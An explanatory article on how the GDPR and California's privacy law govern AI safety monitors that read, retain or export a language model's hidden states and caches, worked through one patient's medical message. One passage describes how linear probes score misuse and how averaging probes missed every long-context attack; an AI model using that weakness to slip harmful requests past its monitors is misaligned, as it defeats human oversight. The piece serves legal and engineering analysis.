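# Privacy law and the monitoring of AI systems: limits on storing and exporting internal model states

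## What an AI monitor reads, stores and sends

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use software called monitors to check the models while they work. A monitor might look for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model is stating something false. It can block the request, alert a human reviewer or log what it found. Many monitors examine only text, meaning the user's prompt and the model's output. Others examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already runs monitors of this second kind on its Gemini models.

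Both sorts can leave records. When a record concerns an identifiable person, privacy law limits what a company may do with it, including how long it may keep the record and where it may send it. The main laws are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). How they apply depends on engineering details, most of which a single request can illustrate.

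### One request, from text to reply

Suppose a patient types a long message into a clinic's app, describing symptoms and asking for advice. The message is 4,112 tokens long, the same length as the longest medical prompt used in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The clinic buys its AI service from a provider that runs Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on rented cloud servers.

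A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, and the model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a row of 4,096 values. The 4,112 rows, one per token, then pass through 32 layers. Each layer produces new rows of the same width and mixes into each row some information from the tokens before it. By the middle of the model, the row for "pain" can reflect that the patient wrote "no" in front of it. The row that a layer produces for one token is called a hidden state or, in many papers, an activation.

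Dong and colleagues write the path from text to hidden states as h = ψ(E(T(x))), where x is the text, T the tokenizer, E the embedding lookup and ψ the layers up to the one of interest. The text is the only input, so the same text through the same model gives the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. Anyone who has kept the text and the model can therefore recompute the states. Recovering the text from the states is harder, though Dong and colleagues recovered most of this prompt from the middle layer.

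After the last layer, the model turns the final row into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. Each new token needs information about all the earlier ones, so the serving software stores two further vectors per token at each layer to avoid recomputing it. According to *CachePrune* (2026), a paper on sharing these vectors between requests, the key vector is used to match one token against another, and the value vector supplies the information to retrieve once there is a match. Together they make up the key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work into a "prefill" phase, which fills the cache from the prompt, and a "decode" phase, which reads the entire cache and adds one entry per layer for each new token. Although the cache exists for speed rather than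 safety, it is an internal state and raises the same legal questions as a hidden state that a monitor has saved.

### How a probe turns a state into a score

A hidden state is a row of unlabelled numbers, yet a very small program can get a useful answer out of it. A probe is a classifier that reads hidden states and returns a score for some property, such as likely misuse. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

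score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single constant. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by its counterpart in w and the products are added up. With three numbers in place of 4,096, the values h = (2, 1, 0.5), w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −0.5 give 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

To find w and b, developers run prompts labeled harmful or harmless through the model and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. Kramár and colleagues take the states from a layer halfway through the model. Their plain linear probe averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt, adds b and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 (a total of 0.5 becomes about 0.62). If the value exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor acts. The probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the hidden states anyway. In a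 prompt as long as the patient's, however, a short harmful passage can have too little effect on the average to cross the threshold. In one comparison the averaging probe missed every long-context attack, and the researchers' newer designs use the highest-scoring token or short window instead.

Probes also flag harmless prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, on a prompt set independent of the training data. A patient's question about how many tablets would be dangerous is this kind of prompt, and the resulting score is a guess about the patient that may be wrong.

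### Four kinds of record

The request can leave four kinds of record. Content is the text of the patient's message and the reply. Internal states are the hidden states and the key-value cache. A score is the number a probe returns. An alert is the message or log entry a monitor produces when a score crosses the threshold, usually with a category, a time and a reference to the request or the account. A safety signal is a score or an alert sent without the content.

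They differ enormously in size. On a sample of English text, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token, so the patient's message comes to about 16,200 characters, or 16 kilobytes. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, which makes 8,192 bytes per token. Hence:

- one layer: 4,112 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 34 MB
- all 32 layers: 34 MB × 32 ≈ 1.1 GB

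Li and colleagues calculate the size of the key-value cache as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number. The 2 accounts for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units of the attention mechanism. For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 key-value heads of size 128, the result is about 539 MB.

| Record | For the patient's message | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the text | 16 KB |
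| Internal state | hidden states, one layer | 34 MB |
| Internal state | hidden states, all 32 layers | 1.1 GB |
| Internal state | key-value cache | 539 MB |
| Score | one number | 2 to 4 bytes |
| Alert | category, time, request number | under 1 KB |

These figures cover only the prompt. A 500-token reply would add about 4 MB per layer and 66 MB of cache. The model is also small by current standards. In the largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers of width 16,384, the same message would produce 135 MB at one layer and 17 GB across all layers.

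One layer of hidden states is about 2,000 times the size of the text, but it adds no new facts about the patient, because the model computed it entirely from the same 16 kilobytes of text and its own fixed weights. The hidden states may, however, make it easy for a probe to extract something the patient never stated, such as a probable diagnosis.

A smaller state is not necessarily more private. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that the cache for Vicuna-7B, an older model of the same width and depth whose heads do not share keys and values, takes 524,288 bytes per token, so the patient's message would fill 2.2 GB. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) puts the cache for 100,000 tokens at about 1 GB in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, which implies about 41 MB for the same message. The paper describes this kind of compression as preserving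 the cache's representational power. If this is right, the reduction in size is little indication of how much of the patient's story survives in the cache.

### Reading, retaining and exporting

A monitor can read a state without keeping it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that runs probes on a model while it generates. The library passes selected hidden states to a probe, which returns a signal to continue, flag or abort. The library's logs record the shape and data type of each block of numbers but not the numbers themselves, and operators can add filters that remove further fields before anything leaves the process. Reading still involves short-lived copies. In one of its two modes, the library queues states for the probe to process while the model continues its reply.

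Retention means keeping a record after the request that produced it has been answered. An obvious reason to retain hidden states is research. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk when training probes on a single layer, because developers can then try new designs quickly without running the large model again. Their data included user traffic with personal identifiers removed. They note that other researchers, whose probes use many layers, prefer to regenerate the states during training because storage grows with the number of layers. The states from ten thousand messages like the patient's would take up about 340 GB at one layer and nearly 11 TB at all 32. Regenerating them saves that space but requires keeping the text.

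Providers keep key-value caches to save money. Serving software used to free the cache as soon as a request ended, but Li and colleagues describe a shift towards systems that keep caches, move them between machines and reuse them across requests. Usage statistics in *LMCache* (2025), a paper on one such system, show that the caches outgrow the memory of the graphics processors, so operators move them to ordinary memory or other storage. Ray and colleagues calculate that storing a DeepSeek-V4-Pro cache on Amazon's cloud costs less than recomputing it if it is kept for a day, but more if it is kept for a month. A provider may therefore keep internal states computed from a patient's data even if it does not use them for monitoring.

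Export means sending a record to another organisation, device or country. Size is hardly an obstacle. Ray and colleagues estimate that sending 1 GB takes about 0.8 seconds on a fully used 10-gigabit link and costs about nine cents in network charges. The patient's hidden states from all 32 layers would take under a second to send. Ray and colleagues also propose a network in which caches move freely between regions and cloud companies, placed according to cost and speed. The proposal does not describe current practice, and it treats transfers between regions and companies purely as an engineering matter, although privacy law may impose conditions on them.

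Several parties could end up with a copy of the model's internal states. The provider runs the model and can save its states first. The cloud host owns the machines that hold them. The clinic, as the provider's customer, could ask for the records to stay in storage it controls. An outside auditor might receive hidden states to check the model's behaviour, and Dong and colleagues consider an auditor with legitimate access who quietly keeps them. They also consider split systems, in which the patient's own device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting states to a server that runs the rest. In that design, answering a request requires exporting states.

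### The legal terms and the dispute

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. California's near-equivalent is "personal information". Pseudonymised data is personal data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information. The definition in ERA's *Pseudonymisation* requires that additional information to be kept separately and under safeguards. For example, hidden states filed under a random number would be pseudonymised if only the clinic held the list matching numbers to patients. Data is anonymous when nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it. According to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it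 need not be zero.

The law also distinguishes controllers from processors. As ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* summarizes it, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's behalf. The clinic would probably be the controller when the provider answers patients' questions for it. If the provider then decided for itself to keep the hidden states and train its own probes on them, it would have a hard time claiming to be only a processor.

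These definitions are in force, but the EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a proposed package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

This vocabulary leaves open what a stored internal state is. On one view, it is the patient's message in another notation, so whoever stores it has stored the message. On another, its status depends on who holds it. The EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, and gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records, without identifying details, to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's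 own means of identifying people. If the recipient is a processor, however, the data's status is judged from the controller's perspective. The same files might therefore be anonymous for an independent auditor but personal data for one who works on the clinic's instructions.

The other disagreement is over how much a monitor needs to keep. Those who favour retention point out that a request may look harmless until someone compares it with twenty others, and that nobody can investigate a false alarm, or improve the probe that raised it, once the evidence has been deleted. Their opponents want the monitor to read the model's internal state in memory, send a score or an alert if warranted, and delete the rest.

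## What the GDPR requires when a monitor keeps or exports internal states

Suppose the clinic is in France, its AI provider is American, and the hidden states the model computes from the patient's message are personal data. The last assumption is open to dispute, but a cautious operator would make it. Under these assumptions, the GDPR applies to the hidden states much as it does to the patient's file.

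No court ruling or regulator's guidance appears to deal directly with stored hidden states or key-value caches. An EDPB opinion from December 2024 concerns personal data in a trained model's weights rather than the states of a single request. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has come closer with its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), which list monitoring among the stages at which privacy risks can arise in systems built on language models. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and they interpret the treaty Convention 108+ rather than the GDPR. Operators therefore have to apply the GDPR's general rules themselves.

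The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies even to monitors that keep nothing, because it defines "processing" to include consultation, use and erasure as well as storage. A monitor that reads a hidden state in memory and deletes it a moment later has processed personal data. Its operator therefore needs a legal basis for reading the state, and deleting it only relieves the operator of the duties that come with storage.

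The GDPR covers the clinic because the clinic is in the EU, wherever the servers are. It also covers a company with no European office if the company offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A provider that scores messages from patients in France for signs of misuse is arguably monitoring their behaviour, particularly if it follows the same user from one request to the next.

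### Who is responsible for the monitoring

When the provider answers patients' questions, the clinic is the controller and the provider is its processor. The provider is still working on the clinic's behalf if the clinic also asks it to block replies that recommend a dangerous dose, sets the threshold and decides what to log.

When a provider monitors for misuse, it typically writes one usage policy for all its customers, chooses the probes, and decides which alerts its staff will read and how long to keep the evidence. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) argue in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that such a provider is likely to be a controller for the monitoring, because it determines why and how the monitoring happens. Their legal analysis is brief, and its main example is facial recognition. But the data they list as open to audit by a provider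 include "intermediary feature vectors" generated while the service handles a request, which is a fair description of hidden states. They expect some by-products of this kind to be personal data.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A company's role can also differ from one operation to the next. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website operator was a controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helped to determine. An AI provider can therefore be a clinic's processor when it generates a reply and a controller when it then saves the hidden states for its own research.

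A provider might argue that it screens for misuse on the clinic's behalf, because screening is part of the service and the contract lists it among the clinic's instructions. This argument has some merit when the monitor protects the clinic's own service, since processors have security duties too. It is much weaker when the provider would run the same monitor whether or not the clinic wanted it. Training new probes to benefit other customers is even harder to present as the clinic's purpose.

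If the provider is a controller, Article 14 requires it to tell patients what data it holds about them, why, and where the data came from, generally within a month. Since the provider probably has no way to contact patients, it would have to ask the clinic to pass on the notice. The clinic would also have to justify disclosing medical information to another controller.

### The legitimate-interest test

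Article 6 lists six legal bases for processing, and a controller needs at least one. The clinic can answer the patient on the basis of their contract. A provider that monitors for its own purposes has fewer options. Consent is a poor fit, because people planning misuse would refuse it. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American statute would not qualify. The EU AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, but its logging rules do not mention hidden states. That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's rights and interests override it. Public authorities cannot use this basis when performing their tasks, so a French public hospital that ran its own monitor would have to rely on its public-interest task instead.

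Courts and regulators apply this provision as a three-step test: whether the provider has a legitimate interest, whether the processing is necessary for that interest, and whether the person's rights outweigh it. A provider should pass the first step easily. Stopping a model from helping with a cyberattack or a poisoning is clearly a legitimate interest, and the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can qualify too.

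Storing hidden states is harder to justify as necessary than reading them. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages like the patient's in a month and the monitor flags 1% of them. Saving one layer of hidden states takes 3.4 GB for the 100 flagged messages and 340 GB for all 10,000. Reviewers can investigate every alert using only the states from flagged messages, so the provider would have to explain why it needs to keep those from the other 9,900.

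A provider may be able to justify using data from patients' messages to train a probe. Developers need examples of harmless medical questions to teach the probe not to flag them, and patients would benefit from fewer false alarms. But the processing is not necessary if less intrusive data, such as messages from volunteers or invented messages, would work about as well. A provider that has never tried these will find it hard to show that they are inadequate.

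The balance depends on what the patient could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what might happen to the patient as a result. Article 6 also calls for particular protection of children. Patients who write to a clinic might expect some automated check for abuse, but they would hardly expect an American company to improve its classifiers by keeping data from which their symptoms could be reconstructed. Short retention, restricted access and an opt-out that requires no reasons all help the provider's case.

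### Health data needs a further justification

Article 9 prohibits processing health data, as well as data revealing such things as political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not one of these exceptions, so passing the three-step test is not enough to permit processing the patient's message.

The clinic can use the exception for medical diagnosis and the provision of care if a professional bound by secrecy does the processing or is responsible for it. A monitor that checks the AI's advice for dangerous errors plausibly belongs to the provision of care, but a provider's monitor for cyberattacks does not. Several other exceptions, including those for substantial public interest, public health and scientific research, depend on a specific EU or national law.

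Javadi and colleagues conclude that such monitoring can probably rely only on the explicit consent of the people concerned. They point out that the provider cannot tell which requests contain sensitive data, or whom to ask for consent, until it has processed them. They suggest that providers may have to treat large amounts of monitoring data as if all of it were sensitive.

The dilemma is milder for the clinic, which knows that its patients will write about their health and can ask for consent before the first message. But patients can withdraw consent at any time, and if the clinic refuses to answer anyone who does not agree to the provider's research, it is doubtful that those who agree do so freely. A patient who describes her adult daughter's epilepsy also cannot consent on the daughter's behalf. For a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may mention an illness in the middle of a question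 about train times, the dilemma is as serious as Javadi and colleagues suggest. One way out they point to is the public-interest exception, which could apply if the EU or a member state required providers to monitor for misuse and wrote adequate safeguards into the law.

The proposed Digital Omnibus might also change the law here. White reports that the member states want to allow the use of sensitive data in training AI models, with new safeguards. It is unclear whether this would cover training a probe, and it would not cover the day-to-day storage of internal states. The proposal is not law, and negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its position. The proposal also still faces opposition. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), which the French human-rights league LDH published on 19 November,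 urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

### Purpose, quantity and time

A legal basis covers only the purpose for which the controller invoked it. Under Article 5, controllers must collect data for specified purposes and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) requires a controller judging compatibility to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

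Suppose the provider keeps a patient's key-value cache overnight so that a follow-up question takes less computation to answer, and its researchers then want to train a probe on the stored caches. The new use looks incompatible with the original purpose because the two are only weakly linked and the data is medical. The provider might call the work scientific research, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. But it would still need a separate exception under Article 9 to use the medical data, and it would have to tell patients about the new purpose before using their data for it.

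Article 5 also limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. If a probe reads one layer, there is no good reason to save all 32. But dropping the other 31 protects the patient less than the saving in space suggests, since Dong and colleagues recovered most of the message from the middle layer alone. Saving only the rows for the passage that triggered an alert would protect the patient more, although these rows also reflect some of the earlier text.

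The GDPR sets no specific limit on how long a provider may keep internal states, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed* confirms. Controllers may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with longer periods possible for research under safeguards. The Commission adds that organisations must securely delete data once the purpose has ended and they no longer need it. Its view carries particular weight for the many American technology companies that have their European headquarters in Ireland.

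The GDPR sets no fixed retention limit, but the controller must justify the period it chooses by the work the records support. Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, and Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell patients the period or the criteria for setting it. If reviewers close nearly all alerts within a week and users have 30 days to appeal against a suspension, the provider can defend keeping flagged states for about five weeks. It would have no comparable reason to keep unflagged states after the reply. A general hope that the data will be useful to researchers does not justify any particular period.

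The same reasoning applies to caches. A provider that keeps them only to save money cannot justify storing them for a month, because by Ray and colleagues' figures that costs more than recomputing them.

### Design, security and impact assessment

Article 25 requires controllers to build these limits into their systems. By default, a system should process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This applies to the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. A monitoring tool that saves every layer unless an engineer turns the feature off would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Khatri's library comes closer to meeting it because it keeps the states themselves out of its logs.

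Article 32 also requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, and mentions encryption and pseudonymisation as possible measures. The clinic's stored states need roughly the protection that it gives to medical records, because researchers have recovered a lot of text from such files, even though they contain only unlabelled numbers. If someone steals them, the controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. It can skip this only if a risk to patients is unlikely, which it could not safely assume unless the files were encrypted and the key was safe.

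The controller may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any of this begins. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and gives large-scale processing of health data as an example. A doctor working alone would normally fall outside that example. The clinic probably needs an assessment, because the French regulator, CNIL, lists health institutions' processing of patient data for care among the operations that require one.

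The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. A useful assessment of stored states would record which layers the monitor saves and who can open them. It would also report an attempt to reconstruct patients' messages from a sample of them, because otherwise the clinic would be guessing at the main risk. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins, under Article 36. The Council of Europe draft emphasises that carrying out an assessment does not make processing legitimate, and that the right conclusion may be not to start.

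### What the patient can demand

The patient has a right under Article 15 to know whether a controller is processing their data, for what purpose, for how long and who has received it, and to obtain a copy. The controller has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. But the patient could learn nothing from a copy of 34 MB of hidden states. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, so a controller that still has the message should probably supply it and explain what it computed from the text and stored. If the controller has kept only the states, it is unclear whether it would have to reconstruct the message from them. A provider with a secret model might refuse to release raw states, arguing that they reveal how the model works. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others, but this would be a weak reason to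 withhold the rest of the information.

Suppose the provider has saved the states without any name or account number. Under Article 11, a controller need not collect extra information just to identify people and answer their requests. If it can show that it is unable to identify the patient, the rights of access and erasure do not apply unless the patient supplies information that makes identification possible. The patient may be able to do this easily by sending in the original message, which the provider could run through the same model again to search its files for a match.

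Article 17 gives the patient a right to erasure when, for example, the data is no longer necessary, the patient withdraws the consent that the processing relies on, or the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions, including one for data that the controller needs for legal claims. To comply, the provider has to find every copy, which may mean searching research datasets, backups and caches on several kinds of storage. An index linking patients to their states makes this search practical, but it also makes the states easier to trace to a person. The provider must also inform anyone to whom it disclosed the data, such as an outside auditor, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. Deleting the states does not undo the training of a probe that has already used them. Separate investigation would be needed to determine whether the weights of a linear probe fitted to many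 messages reveal anything about one patient.

The right to object, in Article 21, matters most when the provider relies on legitimate interests. Once a patient objects on grounds relating to their own situation, the provider must stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the patient's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The provider could make a good case for continuing to read states in memory, because the monitor would be of little use if attackers could opt out. It would find it much harder to show compelling grounds for keeping an innocent patient's states in a training set. Until the objection is resolved, the patient can demand under Article 18 that the provider store the data but not use it, so the provider needs a way to block the use of individual records.

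### Contracts and other recipients

Sending states to another organisation adds duties. If the recipient is a processor, Article 28 requires a contract that describes the data and the purpose and binds the processor to follow documented instructions. The contract must also provide for audits and for the deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The provider needs the clinic's written authorisation before it engages another processor, such as the cloud host.

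A standard contract might define customer data as prompts and outputs. That would leave it unclear whether the deletion clause covers hidden states and caches, so the clinic would benefit from naming them in the contract. An auditor that decides independently what to investigate is probably a separate controller and needs its own legal basis, including an exception under Article 9.

Article 9 lets member states add conditions for health data, and France has done so. Companies that host such data for care providers need HDS certification, and a 2024 revision of the standard requires them to store the data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If the hidden states that the provider stores for the clinic count as health data, the provider probably can't keep them in an American data centre, even if the GDPR would permit the transfer.

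### Transfers to the United States

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EEA. The EDPB treats remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer, so the restrictions apply to files on a server in Paris if the provider's staff in California can open them. If the model runs in Virginia, the patient's text leaves the EEA before the model computes any states, so the clinic needs a transfer mechanism from the start. If the provider instead runs the model in Paris and sends only the hidden states to its safety team in California, it still transfers personal data, even though the text stays in Europe. The restrictions continue to apply if the team passes the states on to an auditor in a third country.

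The simplest mechanism is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. Its 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of commitments enforceable by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. The clinic has to check that its provider has joined.

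The framework is in force, but its future is uncertain. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice struck down two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a first challenge to the current framework, brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe. According to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the judges ruled on the substance without deciding whether Latombe was entitled to sue. Latombe appealed in October 2025, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

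A separate problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The adequacy decision had cited their protection from removal. In a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) asked the Commission to assess closely whether the judgment affects the framework. The General Court had already noted, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*, that the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if US law changes.

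American and European officials have played down the danger. At a conference in November, a US official said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments, and Louisa Klingvall of the Commission was also confident but said the assessment was ongoing. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, argue that the procedure for complaints about US surveillance survives the judgment. Max Schrems, who brought the cases against both earlier frameworks, disagrees about the judgment's significance and said in August that a new challenge was being prepared. The clinic can rely on the framework now, but it would be unwise to let years of records build up in the United States on the assumption that the framework will last.

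The main alternative is Article 46, which lets the parties adopt standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission. Duball reports Klingvall's view that *Slaughter* does not affect these clauses, because they rely on other institutions for enforcement. This seems right, but a victory for Latombe could affect them. His case concerns bulk collection by US intelligence agencies and the independence of the court that hears complaints about it. Since 2020, companies using the clauses have had to assess whether the recipient country's law undermines them, and a ruling against US surveillance law would count heavily against transfers to the US.

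Encryption can reduce the risk for some uses. If the provider stores the states in the United States and only the clinic, in France, holds the key, an American agency that obtains the files cannot read them. But an ordinary probe cannot run on encrypted states, and if the provider has the key, an agency can demand the readable version. In its guidance on transfers, the EDPB recognises this limit for cloud services that need unencrypted data. Removing the patient's name from the file is not an adequate substitute for encryption, because anyone who recovers the message from the states may find the name in it.

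## What California's privacy law requires of the same records

If the clinic were in Los Angeles instead of France, the CCPA would probably not apply to the patient's message. *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026) quotes an exemption for medical information governed by California's medical-confidentiality act, and for health information that clinics and their contractors hold under federal privacy rules. The CCPA matters more when a Californian types the same message into a general-purpose chatbot that the AI provider runs under its own name.

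The CCPA protects California residents, whom it calls consumers. It binds for-profit companies that do business in the state, decide why and how to process personal information, and meet one of three thresholds. According to the statutory definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), these are annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation), buying, selling or sharing the data of 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing data. The large AI providers easily exceed the revenue threshold. A public hospital is not covered, nor is a start-up with $5 million in revenue that sells no data. The law calls a covered company a "business", which is roughly the GDPR's controller, and a "service provider" is roughly a processor.

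### Whether a cached state is personal information

Under the CCPA, personal information is information that relates to a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) added a list of formats to this definition, effective January 2025. Under the bill, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

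The last phrase most naturally describes a trained model, such as one that can recite a real person's address from its training data. A stored key-value cache is not an AI system and outputs nothing by itself. A provider might add that lawmakers considered naming raw numbers and decided against it. An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", and the final text dropped those words. (Industry groups were still unhappy. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) asked the governor for a veto, partly because the groups thought the bill misdescribed the formats in which personal information exists.)

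The provider's argument is weak, because the list of formats is expressly open-ended and a cache closely resembles two of the items on it, compressed and encrypted files. Those files also look like noise until someone opens them with the right program or key. A hidden state can be decoded with the model, which Dong and colleagues used to recover most of a message. The change in the draft also suggests that lawmakers cared about whether personal information can be recovered, and the model can be used to recover it from a stored state.

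A cached state may be easier to link to a particular person than a trained model's weights. The cache comes from one conversation, and the provider often files it under an account or session number. Weights blend the influence of a vast number of documents, so it can be hard to show that they contain anything about one person.

However, AB 1008 settles only the question of format. The information must still relate to a consumer or be linkable to one, so the states from an anonymous question about train times may fall outside the definition of personal information, just as the question's text would. No court or agency appears to have applied the amendment to caches or hidden states. These states also don't count as "neural data," a category of sensitive information that covers only measurements of a person's nervous system.

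Deidentified data is not personal information, but data qualifies as deidentified only if nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to reidentify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. Deleting the account number from the Californian's hidden states would not be enough if inversion, the recovery of text from states, produced a message with a name in it. The business may test for this itself, since the statute allows attempts at reidentification to check whether the deidentification process works. Even states stripped of identifying information do not qualify if the business gives them to researchers without the required contract.

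### What the provider may keep, and for how long

The central rule is section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code. It lets a business collect, use, retain and share personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it collected the information for, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it was collected. A regulation expands on this rule (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

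The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) tie the purpose to what the consumer would reasonably expect, which depends on factors such as the consumer's relationship with the business, the amount of information and the clarity of the notice. Necessity depends on the minimum information needed for that purpose, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards, such as encryption or automatic deletion after a set time.

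As under the GDPR, reading states in memory is easier to justify than keeping them to train a probe. The regulations treat fixing errors in a service the consumer requested as closely linked to the original purpose, and using cloud-storage data to develop unrelated facial recognition as weakly linked. Training a probe to reduce false alarms in the same chatbot is closer to fixing errors, but training one to sell as a separate product is closer to the facial recognition example and would probably need the user's consent.

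At or before collection, the business must also tell consumers how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide. The categories are broad, and none describes hidden states. The closest is probably "internet or other electronic network activity information". If that category applies, a provider could give one retention period for chat logs and hidden states together, without mentioning that it stores the states. The period must still be accurate for both. If the provider deletes the text after 30 days but its researchers keep the states for two years, a notice that gives the period as 30 days is false.

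Consumers can direct a business to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes information it collects and analyses about their health. This right does not cover uses that are necessary and proportionate for certain purposes, including resisting malicious or illegal actions and maintaining or improving the safety of the business's own service. In an example from the regulations, an employer may use biometric data to control access to secure areas, but that security purpose does not justify keeping the data indefinitely or using it to develop commercial products. A provider would have similar trouble defending a permanent archive of model states on security grounds. Improving its own service would be a stronger justification, but the provider would still have to show that it needs the archive.

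### When the provider works for another business

If the Californian instead reaches the model through an airline's app, the airline is the business and the AI provider is its service provider. The regulations let the provider use the airline's customer data to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity, even if their contract does not mention this use. The provider may also use the data internally to improve its services, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for someone else.

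The regulations use an email-marketing company as an example of the second permission. The company may study how one client's customers respond to messages and use what it learns to improve its service for everyone, but it may not send another client's messages to the first client's mailing list. By the same logic, the AI provider could train a probe on states from the airline's customers and run it for all its clients, as long as it kept no more than it needed. Under the GDPR, deciding to do this would probably make the provider a controller.

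The contract must still name specific purposes and prohibit other uses. A recipient without a compliant contract is not a service provider, and giving it personal information may count as a sale, which consumers can opt out of. A provider that gives hidden states to an outside laboratory in return for research results should therefore sign a compliant contract first.

### The regulations in force since January 2026

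In July 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted new rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives later deadlines for some requirements.

A business must complete a risk assessment before it begins certain activities, including processing sensitive personal information. Using a probe to score messages for signs of suicidal intent would almost certainly count as such processing. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the business must complete the assessment by 31 December 2027.

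The assessment must give a specific purpose, and the regulations reject "security purposes" as too generic. "Detecting requests for help with breaking into networks" would be closer to what they ask for. The operator must also record:

- the minimum personal information it needs
- how long it plans to keep each category
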